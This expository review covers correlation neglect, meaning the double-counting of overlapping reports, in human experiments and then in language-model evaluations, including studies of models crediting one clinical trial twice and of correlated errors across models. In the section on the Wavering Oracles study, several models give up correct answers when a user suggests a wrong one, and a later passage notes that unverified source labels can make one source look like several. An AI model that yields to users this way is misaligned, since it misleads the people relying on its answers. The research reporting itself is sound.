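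Chen raises a different objection, that ignoring correlations can be sensible when an investor has to estimate them from past returns. A hundred shares have 4,950 pairwise correlations, and errors in estimating them can lead to extreme portfolios. Chen cites DeMiguel and colleagues (2009), who found that an equal split can beat a range of optimized portfolios, and Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), who set every correlation to zero, kept the variances, and did better still. Chen finds that a compromise works better than either ignoring correlations or relying fully on the estimates. It keeps the direction in which shares move together but shrinks the strength of the relationship, so that an estimated correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.41.

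The same trade-off appears in the factory. Suppose the company wants to know the covariance between sustainability and profit. The true value is 0.045, so assuming zero gives an error of 0.045. Estimating the covariance from n project records gives a typical error of about 0.226 ÷ √n. Assuming independence is therefore the better guess until the company has about 25 records. With 100 records, the estimate's typical error is about half the error from assuming independence.

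Chen's argument is about markets, so it doesn't justify correlation neglect by the students in Berlin or at Penn State, who knew the exact probabilities and had nothing to estimate. The students might have been following a habit that works well elsewhere, but the Frankfurt results suggest otherwise. People who distrust noisy data should rely more on a table of exact probabilities than on 60 random draws, and the Frankfurt participants did the opposite.

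### What a closer test would need

The naive company knows only the totals of its table, not the inner cells. Almost all participants in these experiments had the inner cells, or the rule that generates them, and the researchers tested whether they used them. The two situations call for different remedies, since someone who learns readily from joint returns may still have no better method than multiplying the totals when those are all they know.

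A closer test would give people only the two marginals, ask what share of cases have both properties, and then let them act on an adviser's recommendation. The nearest existing test is a condition in which Khemlani and colleagues asked for both single probabilities first. In that condition, people came close to the product of the two 42% of the time.

What the others do matters for predicting how an adviser will treat them. In the original factory example, a company that averaged would put the share of projects that are both sustainable and profitable at 32.5%. The true share is 15%, and the product prior gives 10.5%. If the company acted on its estimate, it would think that 93% of sustainable projects make a profit. The consultant could then recommend exactly the sustainable projects and get her maximum payoff of 1. The company would get 0.65, less than the 0.70 it would get by ignoring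 her or the 0.758 it would get with the product prior.

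## Testing whether people double-count reports

Researchers can test for double counting without knowing what the right belief is. They give two groups the same information but repeat part of it for only one group. People who handle the repetition properly will end up with the same beliefs in either group, so a systematic gap means that people are making a mistake. Enke and Zimmermann ran the best-known test of this kind at the University of Bonn.

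### The same numbers in two formats

The participants, mostly students, estimated how many items an imaginary container held. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. In one task the container held 10 items and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The uncorrelated group saw those numbers. The correlated group saw A's number and messages from three "intermediaries", programs that each averaged A's number with one other computer's.

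| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated group | 12 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 7.75 |
| Correlated group | 12 | 10.5 | 11 | 6 | 9.88 |

Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and a hidden number can work out that the hidden number is 9. Both should therefore answer about 7.75. Someone who averages the four messages as if they were independent gives A's number a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4, because it makes up all of one message and half of each of the other three.

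You can also compute the right answer directly by adding the three intermediaries' messages, subtracting A's number and halving the result: (10.5 + 11 + 6 − 12) ÷ 2 = 7.75. If the intermediaries' messages stay the same, a higher number from A means that the hidden numbers were lower, so it should pull the estimate down. Eyster and Rabin (2014) call this anti-imitation, and few people would find it natural.

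Enke and Zimmermann measure how far each person falls into the trap. They suppose that a partly naive person's guess at a hidden number lies somewhere between the hidden number and the intermediary's message. If naivety is 0, he recovers the hidden number exactly, and if it is 1, he takes the message at face value. A message lies halfway between A's number and the hidden one, so each guess is off by naivety × ½ × (A's number − hidden number). Adding the three errors and dividing by four gives

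estimate = correct estimate + naivety × 3/8 × (A's number − average of the hidden numbers)

In the example the hidden numbers average 6.33, which is 5.67 below A's number. Three-eighths of 5.67 is 2.125, the gap between 7.75 and 9.88. The measure therefore reduces to

naivety = (stated estimate − correct estimate) ÷ (fully naive estimate − correct estimate)

The median answer in the correlated group was 9.1, which corresponds to a naivety of 0.64. Each person did ten such tasks without feedback, and Enke and Zimmermann used the median of the ten values as that person's score. They paid up to €10 for accuracy in one randomly chosen task. Before starting, participants had to calculate some intermediaries' messages from sample numbers, so they knew how the overlap arose.

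In nine of the ten tasks, the groups' answers differed significantly in the predicted direction. In the remaining task, the uncorrelated group's median was well above the correct estimate. Median naivety was 0.68 in the correlated group and 0.05 in the uncorrelated group. The correlated group earned about €2.70 less, close to half of participants' average earnings for accuracy.

These errors would be hard to learn from. A's number is as likely to be too high as too low, so a naive person is right on average, but his estimates vary too much. In the example, his estimate of 9.88 was closer to the true value of 10 than the correct estimate was.

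The scores had two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. People with better school grades and scores on a reasoning test were less naive. Tripling the payment made people take longer over the tasks, but median naivety was still 0.65. The share of people in each group is less certain. Enke and Zimmermann fitted a model with two types, which put 17% of people in a group near 0 and 83% in a group that averaged 0.79 and whose answers varied a lot between tasks. Someone who usually answered correctly but made a couple of large errors would fit the second group better, so 17% probably understates the share who mostly accounted for the overlap.

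### Noticing the overlap or doing the sums

To answer correctly, a participant has to notice that the messages overlap, realize that she can recover the hidden numbers, and do the arithmetic. Enke and Zimmermann changed the task in several ways to find out which of these steps people get wrong.

| Version of the correlated task | People | Median naivety |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47 | 0.68 |
| Tripled payment | 47 | 0.65 |
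| Free choice of when to start after reading | 46 | 0.24 |
| Stated prior and a fourth intermediary | 48 | 0.39 |
| Two computers, one intermediary | 47 | 0.00 |
| Two computers, three intermediaries | 47 | 0.25 |
| Both formats, alternating | 47 | 0.02 |
| Hint to think about the intermediaries | 46 | 0.09 |
| Hint to recover the computers' average | 47 | 0.00 |

Neglect disappeared with two computers and one intermediary, but the intermediary's message was the average of the only two numbers, so people could copy the right answer without doing any sums. The version with three intermediaries keeps the arithmetic the same and adds messages. If computer A reports 12 and computer B reports 9, the participant sees 12 from A, then 10.5 (the average), 12 again and 11.25 (three parts A to one part B) from the intermediaries. The right answer is still the 10.5 on the screen, but the four messages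 average 11.44. Average naivety was 0.34 higher than in the small version, so extra messages alone can bring neglect back.

In the alternating version, each person got five tasks in each format, with instructions to watch which format applied. Average naivety fell from 0.54 to 0.29. The uncorrelated group, whose numbers didn't overlap, averaged 0.24 through ordinary errors, so little neglect remained. Neither the alternating version nor the hint to think carefully about the intermediaries explained how to solve the problem. The last hint did specify what to calculate, and most people then calculated it.

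So most participants could do the calculation but didn't see that they needed to. Enke and Zimmermann can't say whether people overlooked the overlap or noticed it without realizing that they could correct for it. Everybody had passed a test on how the messages were produced, so knowing this was evidently not enough. Kallir and Sonsino's investors similarly noticed a correlation without using it.

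The baseline figure of 0.68 is less certain than the direction of the effect. The version with a free starting time used the same messages, but its median was only 0.24. Comparing medians between studies is risky because a modest change in the share of naive people can move the median a lot when scores cluster near 0 and 1.

### Markets and newspapers

Economists often expect markets to correct individual mistakes, because people who know better can profit from them, but Akerlof and Shiller argued in 2009 that stories people retell can drive prices. Enke and Zimmermann tested this by having 288 people trade assets in groups of four buyers and four sellers. An asset's value was the number participants had to estimate, and everyone in a group saw the same messages. After each of ten rounds, participants learned the true value and their own profits.

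Prices differed between the correlated and uncorrelated markets in the predicted direction in nine of the ten rounds, though the evidence was weak in two of these. For an asset worth 10,000, the independent numbers implied 7,232 and full neglect implied 4,888. The median price was 7,575 in the uncorrelated markets and 6,250 in the correlated ones. The distortion didn't shrink over the ten rounds. Naive traders held more assets when prices were too high and fewer when prices were too low, and they earned less.

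The traders with roughly correct beliefs didn't correct prices, partly because the rules limited how much each could buy or sell and partly because they were cautious. When neglect made assets too cheap, these traders ended up with only 7.7 of the 16 assets on average. In a real market, a confident investor can take a much larger position, so the experiment may exaggerate the effect of neglect on prices. Double counting is also harder to detect in real markets, because a reprinted story informs people who missed the original, and a price can therefore rise after a reprint even if nobody double-counts. A rise that later reverses would be better evidence of double counting.

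In *Confidence, Self-Selection, and Bias in the Aggregate* (2023), Enke, Graeber and Oprea tested another way for institutions to filter out mistakes. They gave more than 2,000 online participants 15 tasks that produce well-known errors, including a version of the correlation task. Participants then chose how much to bet on their answer, how much to bid for a bonus that depended on it, or how many votes to cast for it in a committee. If people who are wrong have doubts, they should bet, bid or vote less, and the group's result should improve. This happened for several errors, but it barely reduced correlation neglect. The researchers found tentative evidence that confidence is least related to accuracy in tasks with a strong intuitive answer, such as the correlation task.

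Most everyday reports don't come with a diagram of how they overlap. In a further experiment, Enke and Zimmermann used two real newspaper articles about German economic growth in 2012. One reported a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. The other reported an earlier forecast of 1.3% by one of those institutes, whose view the joint forecast already included. People who read only the joint forecast gave a median estimate of 0.82%. The median for those who read both was 1.1%, the simple average of the two forecasts.

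Readers might have moved toward 1.3% for reasons other than double-counting. They might have suspected that the joint forecast gave the institute's view too little weight. The researchers asked 56 readers about this, and seven had suspected it. The effect persisted among the 23 who explicitly said they had not. Readers might also have assumed that the experimenters wouldn't hand out an irrelevant article. The researchers gave another 59 people an extra question about the labor market, so that the second article had a purpose, and their growth estimates were almost the same.

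### Learning from neighbors

In a network, people have to work out for themselves how much the reports they hear overlap. Ann, Ben and Carl, the friends estimating the cost of a roof, double-counted because they averaged estimates that already included one another's. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) tested for this habit with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students in Mexico City. Each participant got a private clue about which of two states was true and made a guess. In later rounds, they saw their neighbors' previous guesses and guessed again.

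Chandrasekhar and colleagues compared two types of learner. A Bayesian infers what each neighbor must have known from his guess, and allows for neighbors who may not reason this way. A DeGroot learner, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, follows the majority of the previous guesses and often double-counts, as the three friends did. The researchers estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian.

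These shares depend on a model that allows only two types, so the other 90% of villagers may not have followed the majority rule exactly. A person may also follow the majority because the Bayesian calculation is too hard, rather than because she overlooks the repetition. The sums in Bonn took a minute or two, while a Bayesian in a network has to reason about what her neighbors think about their neighbors.

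Other network experiments have had mixed results. Enke and Zimmermann describe the results of Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015) and of Grimm and Mengel (2016) as consistent with correlation neglect, and those of Corazzini and colleagues (2012), Möbius, Phan and Szeidl (2013) and Weizsäcker (2010) as less consistent with it.

The clearest contrary result is in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2021). Participants took turns estimating a good's value after seeing a private signal and all the earlier estimates. Suppose three people have equally reliable signals. The first states her signal, and the second states the average of hers and his own. The third needs only the second statement, which already contains both signals, so he should give it two-thirds of the weight and his own signal one-third.

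| Weight the third person gives to | First signal | Second signal | Own signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Neglects redundancy | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Overconfident | less than 1/3 | less than 1/3 | more than 1/3 |

Someone who neglects redundancy averages the two statements and his own signal, which gives the first signal too much weight, while someone who is overconfident gives too much weight to his own signal. Angrisani and colleagues found that behavior was consistent with overconfidence and inconsistent with redundancy neglect. Participants in Bonn had no signal of their own to overrate. People who give too little weight to what others say may double-count less in practice because they discount all of it.

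### When people give overlapping reports too little weight

Experts can double-count too. On the day of the 2016 US presidential election, the statistician Andrew Gelman wrote that he and a colleague had updated their forecast without allowing for correlation in the partial information from early-voting tallies. *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation* (Hossain and Okui, 2019) quotes him at the start, and finds that people also make the opposite mistake when the overlap is slight.

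They asked 172 people in Amsterdam and Toronto to predict the earnings of invented companies from the forecasts of ten analysts in two groups. In the versions of the experiment shown below, analysts in group A made independent errors with a variance of 500. Those in group B made errors with a total variance of 265, part of which came from an error the whole group shared. Participants knew all of this. The table gives the weight on group B's average when each group supplied five forecasts. The column for full neglect was calculated for this report.

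| Part of group B's error variance that is shared | Best weight on B | Weight under full neglect | Participants' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 65% | 60% |
| 6% | 61% | 65% | 48% |
| 94% | 28% | 65% | 49% |

As in Bonn, participants gave group B far too much weight when the overlap was strong. They gave it too little when the overlap was weak, which pure neglect can't produce.

Participants seem to have underestimated how much the two groups differed in reliability. Hossain and Okui prefer this explanation to the more obvious one, that people overreact to a small correlation, because participants also gave group B too little weight when there was no overlap at all. If they treated standard deviations as variances, the ratio of 500 to 265 would shrink from 1.9 to 1.4, and the best weight on B would seem to be 58%, close to the 60% they chose. The best-fitting model combines this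 error with nearly complete neglect of correlation, and the published version, *Belief formation under signal correlation* (2024), keeps both errors. Eyster and Weizsäcker found a similar error in Berlin, where students' portfolios reflected only part of the difference in risk between assets.

One comparison in their data fits less neatly. When group B supplied a single forecast, it had nothing to overlap with, so it should have got a weight of 17% whether or not the group shared errors. Participants gave it 19% when the group's errors were independent and 10% when they were weakly correlated. It looks as if participants distrusted any forecast from a group described as correlated. But participants in the version with strong correlation gave the single forecast 16%, so the two sets of participants may just have differed.

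After each prediction, participants saw the average prediction of everyone in the room and could revise their own. They should have adopted the average, which combined 12 to 22 people's predictions. Instead, they gave it about 75% to 80% of the weight and their own first prediction the rest, which again suggests that people overrate their own information.

People can also see dependence that isn't there. Ambuehl and colleagues review experiments in which one cause has two effects. Once you know the cause, one effect shouldn't change your expectation of the other, but participants used it anyway. In other experiments, participants treated two independent causes of the same effect as correlated for no apparent reason. A juror who makes this mistake might discount the testimony of two witnesses who had never met.

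In most of these tests, the experimenter describes the overlap. In Bolte and Fan's *Motivated mislearning*, participants had to infer it. Agreement between reports suggests a shared source. Suppose a second report is equally likely to be a copy of the first or independent of it, and that independent reports are right 60% of the time. Two independent reports agree 52% of the time and a copy always agrees, so agreement should raise the probability of a copy from 50% to 66%. Participants gave this clue too little weight. The size of the error depended on whether the signals were welcome, but only when they concerned the participants' own IQ test results rather than an unrelated subject. Bolte and Fan suggest that people may overlook the correlation between flattering signals to keep a good opinion of themselves, though the effect was too small to make participants' beliefs about their scores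 noticeably lopsided.

### Habits that hide neglect or look like it

Many people respond too little to evidence of any kind. Ambuehl and colleagues report that judgments in causal-reasoning experiments also tend to move less than theory predicts. This underreaction can cancel out double counting. Suppose the house buyer hears two reports, each with a Bayes factor of 3 on its own, and counts both but gives each only the square root of its Bayes factor. His total factor is then √3 × √3 = 3, which is correct if the second report only copies the first.

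Averaging has a similar effect. If each report on its own would put the probability at 43%, a buyer who averages the two stays at 43%.

| Buyer's method | One report | Second report a copy | Second report independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 43% | 43% | 69% |
| Double-counts | 43% | 69% | 69% |
| Double-counts and under-reacts | 30% | 43% | 43% |
| Averages | 43% | 43% | 43% |

A researcher who tested only copied reports would conclude that the last two buyers have perfect judgment. Testing independent reports as well would show that neither buyer responds to the source at all, and testing a single report would distinguish between them.

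In the Bonn task, by contrast, averaging is the correct way to combine the hidden numbers but not the messages. Participants with high naivety may therefore have averaged whatever was on the screen without thinking about where it came from. Enke and Zimmermann tested this with two more versions of the task. In one, the intermediaries multiplied independent numbers by 1.5, and nearly everyone corrected for it. In the other, machines added a known constant to the correlated messages. People subtracted the constant, so they did think about how the numbers arose, but they then averaged the resulting messages without correcting for the correlation.

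The uncorrelated control group also makes it possible to separate double counting from unrelated errors. In the version with a stated prior, the prior had a mean of 0 and was as informative as one computer, so the correct estimate was the sum of the four numbers divided by five. In one task the correct estimate was 1,099, but the control group's median was 1,373, almost exactly the plain average of the four numbers, because participants had ignored the prior. A comparison with the Bayesian answer alone would have mixed this error with double counting, but the gap between the groups isolates the effect of the format. The researchers asked only for estimates, so the test doesn't measure the overconfidence that double counting should also cause.

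Participants may also doubt what the experimenter tells them. Those who suspect that supposedly independent sources talk to each other will discount them and look too cautious, while those who suspect that a repeated message contains something new will look naive. Using computers as sources and testing participants on the procedure first reduces these doubts. In a network of real people, the doubts may be justified. If a villager gives her neighbors' agreement little weight because she thinks they copy each other, an observer needs to know what she believes about them before calling this a mistake.

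## Testing whether a language model double-counts reports

Most tests on people compare two groups, because a person who has solved a task in one format remembers it when given the other. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts each new conversation with only the text it receives, so researchers can give the same model both formats and compare its answers directly. The results matter because many people now rely on these programs to read search results for them, and ten pages that support a claim may all be based on one press release.

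### Designing the test

A researcher can test a language model with the example of the house buyer's two neighbors. If both report a leak, the correct probability of a leak is 43% when the second neighbor only repeats the first, 50% when she repeats him half the time, and 69% when she looked at the roof herself. The researcher gives the model each version and compares its answers with these probabilities. As with people, the researcher also needs a version with only one report, to separate double counting from a weak response to all evidence.

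Models can also err in ways that have nothing to do with the source. To remove those errors, the researcher can compare the model's answers with one another:

share of the copy counted = ln(odds after a copy ÷ odds after one report) ÷ ln(odds after an independent report ÷ odds after one report)

Suppose a model answers 43% after one report, 60% after a copied second report and 69% after an independent one. Its odds are 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. The copy doubled the odds and the independent report tripled them, so the share is ln 2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.63. The model gave the copy 63% of the weight it gave a new report, but the copy should have had no weight. The measure is undefined for a model that never responds to a second report, because the denominator is then zero.

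The researcher has to choose how the reports depend on one another. Exact copies are the easiest case because they deserve no extra weight and a model can spot them by matching words. Rewordings also deserve no extra weight but are harder to spot. Partly independent reports deserve some extra weight, and calculating how much requires an exact description of how they were generated. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) give one in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, where each report is right 65% of the time and the correlation between reports from the same source ranges from 0 to 1. Three agreeing reports from one source are equivalent to 1.7 independent reports when the correlation is 0.3, and to 1.3 when it is 0.6.

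Most tests use only copies. According to Shao and colleagues, *Copies or Sources?* (Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers with the exact Bayesian answer, both for independent sensors and for copies of their reports. It also includes summaries written by models, for which there is no exact answer. Shao and colleagues report that the results of this and similar studies depend on the model and the setting.

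A second choice is whether to tell the model that reports share a source. If the researcher does, ignorance of the shared source can't explain double-counting. If she leaves the model to infer it, the right answer is less clear. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, prove that no rule can always recover the sources from the text alone if the same text could have come from one source or several. A model that gives two similar, unlabeled articles slightly less than full weight may therefore be reasoning well. Journalists deal with this by asking where a story came from. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that a newsroom's two-source rule counts independent sources, not publications.

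Asking the model for a probability shows how large its error is, whereas asking it for a choice can hide even heavy double counting, as the company's decisions did.

### The same words in one record or four

Many systems fetch documents and pass them to a language model as a list of separate records. Liu and colleagues tested whether the way a system divides the text into records changes how much weight the model gives it. Like the test in Bonn, theirs compares two formats of the same information.

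Researchers gave a model four 40-word passages from one document, either as one record or as four. The text was identical and came from a single source, so the division should make no difference. They also did the reverse, merging four passages from separate sources into one record. They measured the effect by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to two fixed answers, one of which the passages supported.

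Splitting one source into four records raised the supported answer's share by 10 to 33 percentage points, across four small models and two sets of questions. Merging four sources into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points. The models thus overweighted the split source and underweighted the merged ones.

Part of this effect may come from formatting, because four records have more headings and labels than one. In a stricter version, the model always saw six records with the same total length, some of them empty. The effect still went in the expected direction in all 16 comparisons, but it ranged from only 0.6 to 13.3 points, and four estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero.

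Liu and colleagues then used this stricter format with 48 pairs of invented products. In one condition, four texts in different genres restated the same three-fact advertising brief. In the other, the four texts drew on separate laboratory, panel, endurance and service data. The table compares these results with those for the web pages in the original format. Each number is the percentage-point change in the supported answer's share.

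| Model | Web pages: one source split | Web pages: four sources merged | Products: one brief split | Products: four sources merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +25.2 | −24.7 | +18.5 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +24.4 | −31.6 | +9.7 | −5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +10.3 | −10.1 | +27.4 | −15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | +25.2 | −26.7 | −4.4 | −3.0 |

With the products, two of the eight effects changed sign. The averages also hide large effects of order. For Qwen3-8B, merging the four independent product texts into one record lowered the supported answer by 41 points with the evidence in one order and raised it by 50 with the order reversed. A researcher who tried only one order would have reached a confident conclusion whose direction depended on the order chosen.

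Exact copies had a more consistent effect. Across six models, giving a model four copies of the same text moved its decision by 9 to 52 points toward the answer the text supported. When three of the models wrote an answer and a sentence of explanation, copying moved the answer by 16 to 21 points. Liu and colleagues also cite *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster and colleagues, 2026), which tested 13 models and found that repetition can reverse a model's preference for the more credible source.

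All six models are small, with at most about 14 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest commercial models.

### Two papers from one clinical trial

Larger models may do better when the overlap is explicit. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this on realistic material in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. They used medical papers, several of which often come from the same clinical trial.

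One of their cases concerns erenumab, a drug for preventing migraine. The researchers first give the model the main paper from the STRIVE trial. They then add either a later analysis of the same patients or the main paper from a different trial, ARISE. Both additions support the claim that the drug works, but only the ARISE paper adds independent evidence.

The researchers gave each model two tasks in separate conversations, and the model did not see its answer to one while doing the other. In the recognition task, it saw both candidate papers and had to pick the one from an independent study. In the aggregation task, it saw one added paper and had to judge the combined evidence, including whether the added paper was independent corroboration. The table shows the results for three drugs. A model passed recognition for a drug only if it was right in all ten calls, five with the papers in each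 order.

| Model | Drugs for which it recognized the independent trial | Of these, drugs for which it didn't credit the same trial twice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0 of 3 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 of 3 | – |

The last column leaves out one drug for Qwen3-4B because its aggregation answers broke the required format.

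GPT-5.5 identified the independent trial in all 30 recognition calls but marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all 15 aggregation calls. In 45 control calls, which added either an exact repeat or nothing, it always correctly treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged.

A hint closed a similar gap among the students in Bonn, and telling GPT-5.5 about the overlap also worked. For one drug, the researchers told the model either that the two papers came from the same trial or that it should treat papers from one study as dependent. Either way, it stopped counting the second paper as additional evidence in all five calls, and it still counted the independent trial.

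For two further treatments, the researchers showed the trial identifiers and asked models to combine the evidence by trial. GPT-5.5's error rate fell from four calls in five to none for each treatment. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B still made the error in every call, so showing a model the sources doesn't guarantee that it will use them.

GPT-5.5's original error could have two explanations. The model may not have considered where the papers came from until the prompt raised the subject. Or it may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean any further paper that agrees, and so misread the label without necessarily overweighting the evidence. An explicit policy could have fixed the error in either case. Asking the model for a probability would help to distinguish them, but a second paper can add useful detail that justifies a small increase in that probability. For this reason, Krishna and colleagues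 relied on the label, although they also collected support scores from 0 to 100.

The sample is also small, since the 15 identical errors cover only three drugs. They show that the model is consistent, but they are not 15 separate cases. When the researchers reordered the instructions for the two further treatments, GPT-5.5 still credited the same trial twice in 16 of 20 calls, and it made the opposite error, failing to give an independent trial proper credit, in 6 of 20.

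Telling models about sources can also cause this opposite error. Shao and colleagues cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that statements about sources can weaken a model's response to distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in the natural logarithm of the odds. Even the largest loss is small, equivalent to a model staying at 50% when it should have moved to 53%.

### Messages that trace back to one observer

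Krishna and colleagues tested a few real cases in depth. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 invented scenarios, sending 24,000 requests to each model. In a typical scenario, original observers record something, such as the location of an object, and messengers pass on those records without adding anything. The model then chooses which of two possible states the messages support.

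The comparison closest to the house buyer's problem has two versions. In both, two messengers deliver two messages, but the messages come from one observer's record in the first version and from two observers in the second. Everything else is the same, so a model that ignores the source will make each choice equally often in both versions.

Repetition alone hardly changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices. Repeating one report changed them by 2.0 percentage points, and having a second messenger deliver the same report changed them by 5.7 points. Replacing the shared observer with two separate observers changed them by 58.7 points. On this task, the model clearly distinguished new evidence from an old report delivered by a new messenger.

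The same researchers also varied whether reports shared an original record in a broader design, which changed the observers' track records and the quality of their evidence at the same time. The effect of independence, again in percentage points, was often much smaller there:

| Model | Two messages, one or two observers | Broader design |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.7 | 8.7 |
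| GPT-6 Sol | 42.3 | 0.7 |

GPT-6 Sol seems to handle shared sources well in one design and ignore them in the other, possibly because it relies heavily on track records. In another test, two observers disagreed, and swapping their track records reversed the model's choice every time. If one cue determines the choice, the other cues can't change it, so the choices don't show whether the model detected them.

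Zhang and colleagues didn't calculate correct answers for these scenarios, so the table doesn't rank the models. A change of 75 points isn't necessarily better than one of 42, because the right change depends on how closely balanced the rest of the evidence was. Only an effect near zero is a clear warning sign, and even that might mean the other evidence had already determined the answer.

Their results support the idea that recognizing a fact differs from using it, but they concern how reliable sources are, not whether the sources overlap. Qwen3.8-27B identified the observer with the better track record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two records had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol always identified and followed the better observer. The results from Krishna and colleagues are still more direct evidence that a model can recognize a shared source and then count it twice.

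### Do models update by Bayes' rule?

Before describing a model as a naive receiver, a researcher has to know whether it updates correctly when no reports overlap.

Some recent models double-count reports even when a prompt gives them every relevant number. Shao and colleagues told models the prior, the accuracy of each report and the dependence between reports. When the reports were independent, the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had an average squared gap from the exact posterior of about 0.0001 or less, which means they were typically within about one percentage point of it. When all the reports from one source were certain to agree, Claude Haiku 5.5 had an average squared gap of at least 0.03, about the same as a program that treats every report as independent.

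Most real questions don't come with these numbers, so the weight a model gives to old evidence becomes important. Suppose one coin has landed heads 6 times in 10 tosses and another 60 times in 100. Someone who knows nothing else about the coins would estimate a 60% chance of heads for both. If each coin then lands tails ten times in a row, the first coin's share of heads falls to 30%, but the second's falls only to about 55%. A test that asked only for the first estimate would miss this difference. It would also miss a model counting a copied record as new tosses, which leaves the estimate unchanged but makes it harder to shift than it should be.

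*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) measures this weight in language models. When models reason in writing before answering, they write down how many old observations there were, and their final answer follows that number. If the prompt gives only a rate, such as 60%, the models have no number of observations to combine with the new evidence, and the three models compared in this case supplied different numbers. Researchers testing for double counting should therefore give counts instead of rates and ask for answers both with and without written reasoning. With the reasoning, they can check whether a model counted the shared records twice or counted them correctly and then made an arithmetic mistake.

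Evidence on repeated messages is less clear. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of several messages with the effect predicted from a model's response to a single message. The results suggest that most models are sensitive to at least some forms of dependence between sources. But models also change how much weight they give a message based on claims about its source that nothing in the conversation confirms. An adviser could therefore make one source look like several by labeling each message differently.

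Some models respond to advice in ways that no sensible prior could explain. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, tested ten models on multiple-choice questions. After each answer, a user suggested a different one, which was the correct answer if the model had been wrong and an incorrect one otherwise. A model with some knowledge of the subject should accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones, because its knowledge supports the correct ones.

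| Model | Gave up a right answer after a wrong suggestion | Accepted the right answer after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 48% | 100% |
| Gemma3-4B | 50% | 36% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, so its final answer depended only on what the user said last. Gemma3-4B was more easily talked out of right answers than wrong ones. Testing either model for double counting would reveal little, since neither gives a single report a reasonable weight. GPT-4o came much closer to sensible updating. These models are all older or smaller than the best available in late 2026.

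### When the reports come from several models

So far, the model has been the receiver, but a person can also be the receiver, with models as her sources. If she asks five models the same question and they all give the same answer, she may count five confirmations, as the newspaper reader did.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* to find out how often models share mistakes. For questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They left out the other questions because two good models, like two good forecasters, often agree because both are right.

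| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, since unrelated models can give the same wrong answer when it is plausible. Whatever the cause, a wrong answer that several models give still looks confirmed to the person asking.

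Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Someone who consults the best model from each of five companies will therefore get opinions that are less independent than she expects. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

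Nee and colleagues provide a more recent estimate, though for older models. They found an average correlation of 0.285 between the errors of seven models across 555 questions. The formula for the effective number of reports gives 7 ÷ (1 + 6 × 0.285) = 2.58, so the seven models were worth about two and a half independent ones. With this correlation, no number of equally good models would be worth more than about 3.5 independent ones. The formula is only a rough guide when answers are simply right or wrong.

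The loss also shows in the accuracy of a vote. The best of the seven models was right 95.3% of the time, but the most common answer among the seven was right only 88.6% of the time. A new calculation suggests that shared mistakes, rather than unequal skill, made the vote worse than the best model. If the seven models had the same accuracies but made independent errors, at least four of them would be right on 97% of questions. The vote would then beat the best model, even though the weakest model, which was right only 63% of the time, has an equal vote. On 99.8% of the questions, at least one of the seven was right, so someone who knew which model to trust on each question could nearly always have found the correct answer.

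Agreement between models should therefore raise a person's confidence by less than it seems to. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options, and both choose the same answer. If their errors were independent, this answer would be wrong 2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.285 and they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, it would be wrong 7% of the time, more than three times as often. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different sets of models.

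Shared errors also distort the common practice of using one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and graded other models against them. The grader overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as right. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. The overestimate was often largest for models from the grader's own company.

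Agents built on the same model can make the problem worse by persuading one another. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, a model is more likely to adopt a wrong answer if it already found that answer plausible. Two copies of one model tend to find the same wrong answers plausible, so each is especially likely to accept the other's mistakes.

### A missing test: two facts at once

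All of this evidence concerns reports. None of these studies gives a model the frequencies of two facts and checks whether it multiplies them, so they don't show whether models hold the product prior.

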